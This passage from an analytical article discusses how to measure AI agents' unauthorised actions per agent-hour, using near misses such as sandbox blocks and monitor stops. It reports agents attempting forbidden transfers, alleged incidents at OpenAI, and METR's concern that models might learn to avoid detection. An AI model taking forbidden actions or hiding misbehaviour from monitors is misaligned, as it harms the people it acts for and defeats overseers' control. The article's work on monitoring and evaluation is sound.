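where ten agents running for an hour make ten agent-hours. The 80 cases that California alleges at OpenAI would mean one incident every 1,250 hours if the agents had run for 100,000 hours in total, and one every 1.25 million hours if they had run for 100 million. No company appears to have published such a rate for unauthorised actions, and outsiders can't work one out, because only the companies know how long their agents ran.

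Near misses would provide evidence sooner, since they are more common than accidents. Aviation already relies on them, and NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. For an agent, a near miss might be an attempt that the sandbox blocked or a session that a monitor stopped. Near misses can make up a large share of all incidents. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, but completed a violation in only 41% when the software allowed them.

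A company that improves its monitoring will record more near misses even if its agents behave no worse. A falling count is just as hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's misbehaviour, because more serious problems would probably have come to light too. But it warned that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Companies should therefore report what their monitors cover along with the number of near misses.

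Evaluators could use the same records to check whether short tests predict long runs. If two-hour tests suggest a 0.1% chance of an unauthorised action in each hour, a constant rate implies a 9.5% chance over 100 hours. The chance would be higher for agents that gradually forget their instructions, as OpenAI's did. But 100-hour runs probably also include more impossible tasks, which can themselves lead to unauthorised actions. A fair comparison would give the same task to one agent for 100 hours and to 50 separate agents for two hours each, much as Zhao used repeated runs to study failure. If the long runs produce clearly more unauthorised actions than the short ones combined, evaluators will have to test agents for days, even those that have passed many short tests.
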